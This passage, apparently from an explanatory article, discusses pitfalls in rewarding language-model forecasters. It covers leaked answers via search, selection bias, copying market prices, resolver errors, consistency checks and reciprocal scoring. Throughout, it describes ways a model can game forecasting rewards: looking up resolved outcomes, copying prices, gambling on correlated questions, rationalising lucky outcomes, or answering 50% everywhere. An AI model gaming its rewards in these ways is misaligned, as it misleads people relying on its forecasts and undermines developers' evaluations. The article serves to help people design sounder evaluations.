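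Some measures of AI progress could follow the same pattern, since METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially and could slow. Merrill and colleagues did not test forecasts of AI progress, and stronger models have since appeared. But a yes/no question about whether the horizon will pass eight hours doesn't reveal whether a model's 90% quantile is 100 hours or 100,000. Someone planning for the worst case needs that quantile, and training on the yes/no question alone would not correct it. Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds.

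### Leaked answers and copied prices

Rewarding a model for predicting real outcomes teaches it to forecast only if it can't find out the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that it often can. Search engines return later information even with a date limit. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Ye and colleagues reduced the risk by using a fixed archive of dated news and only events that happened after their model's release.

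The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether various breakthroughs will happen by 2040, each with a 30% chance, and 50 of them happen by 2026. Only those 50 questions have resolved by then, all of them "yes", so a model trained on them would learn to answer 100%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial to answer for someone who knew they had resolved. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now, which excludes any question about whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

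When questions are related, scoring against outcomes can reward a lucky gamble. Suppose one election with even odds decides the answers to 100 questions. A forecaster who says 50% each time gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who answers as if a particular candidate is certain to win scores 0 or 1, which is worse on average but better than 0.25 half the time.

A forecaster can also score well by copying a market price. ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports that submitting that price unchanged would earn 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always forecasting 50% earns 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than the copied price.

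Copying market probabilities is a sensible way to get an accurate forecast, and an outcome reward gives a copied forecast the same score as an identical one reached by independent judgement. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the environment that Ye and colleagues used, withholds market probabilities from the agent, though they may still be quoted in news articles.

### When the resolver makes mistakes

Someone has to establish what happened, and with thousands of questions developers automate this step. Turtel and colleagues' resolver labels each event from later news without access to the forecast or its reasoning, so neither can sway it. But if the resolver is a language model, it can misread an article or apply the question's conditions wrongly. If it gives the wrong label with probability e, an event with a true chance q gets the label "yes" with probability

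q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If a resolver records the wrong outcome 2% of the time, whether or not the event happened, an event with a 50% chance is still recorded as happening 50% of the time, but one with a 0.1% chance is recorded as happening 2.1% of the time. A proper scoring rule would then reward a forecaster for overstating the rare risk about twentyfold. If the resolver instead tended to miss events that got little news coverage, the rule would favour forecasts that were too low.

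Other parts of the process also leave out rare risks. Turtel and colleagues limit stated probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so their training can't teach a model to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for screening questions, which says the answer should not be almost certain. Most questions about catastrophes within the next year would fail that criterion.

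### Questions that resolve late or never

Market prices offer an earlier signal than outcomes. According to Xu and colleagues, using prices instead of outcomes as the reward lowers variance and adds bias. A price is less subject to luck, but a model trained to match it also learns the market's mistakes. Most questions about the distant future also have no active market.

Consistency checks, which can expose contradictions in a grader, also work on forecasters and need neither an outcome nor a price. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of logic, including these:

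| Check | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | AGI by 2040 at 60% requires no AGI by 2040 at 40% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | Rewording the question must not change the forecast |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | AGI by 2030 can't be likelier than AGI by 2040 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | If A is 40%, B is 5% and both is 4%, either must be 41% |

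A forecaster who answers 50% to every question meets all four requirements, so a developer who used these checks as the only reward could end up with a consistent but useless forecaster.

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. The forecaster predicts what a trusted panel will say, and her score is the squared difference between her number p and the panel's median m:

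Score = (p − m)²

A question about AGI by 2100 could then be scored as soon as the panel answered. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which people were randomly assigned to be scored reciprocally, to be scored against outcomes with a proper scoring rule, or simply to report their beliefs. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than simple reporting. It did slightly worse than the proper scoring rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were human, and according to the review, the set-up differed somewhat from true reciprocal scoring.

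A forecaster scored against a panel's opinion does best by predicting that opinion, even when she thinks it is wrong. If she believes a risk is 20% but expects the panel to say 5%, she expects a squared-error penalty of 0.0225 for answering 20% and none for answering 5%. A grader that favours forecasts near its own has the same bias, but here the developer can choose whose opinion counts. If the panel consists of language models trained on similar text, a forecasting model may be able to predict their shared errors easily.

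### Outcomes or reasoning?

When questions resolve within months, outcomes are a better reward for the stated probability than a judge's score, because luck averages out, unlike a judge's bias. Chai and colleagues also improved forecasts with rubric rewards, but they did not compare these with outcome rewards.

However, scoring forecasts against outcomes does not check the reasoning behind them. None of Turtel and colleagues' rewards depended on length, yet the average response was seven times as long under one reward rule as under another. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that rationalises that outcome. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a response that argued for 90% scores higher than one that argued for 30%, however poor its argument. Such luck averages out over many questions, but someone deciding whether to rely on a single forecast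 of AGI still needs to know whether its argument is sound.

A forecaster trained on real outcomes learns from events a few weeks or months away, and nobody can yet check how well that learning carries over to distant questions. A language-model judge can still find an invented source, an arithmetic error, or a higher probability for AGI by 2030 than by 2040, because none of these checks requires knowing the true chance of AGI. It is therefore safer to use the judge to check for such errors than to score the probability itself.
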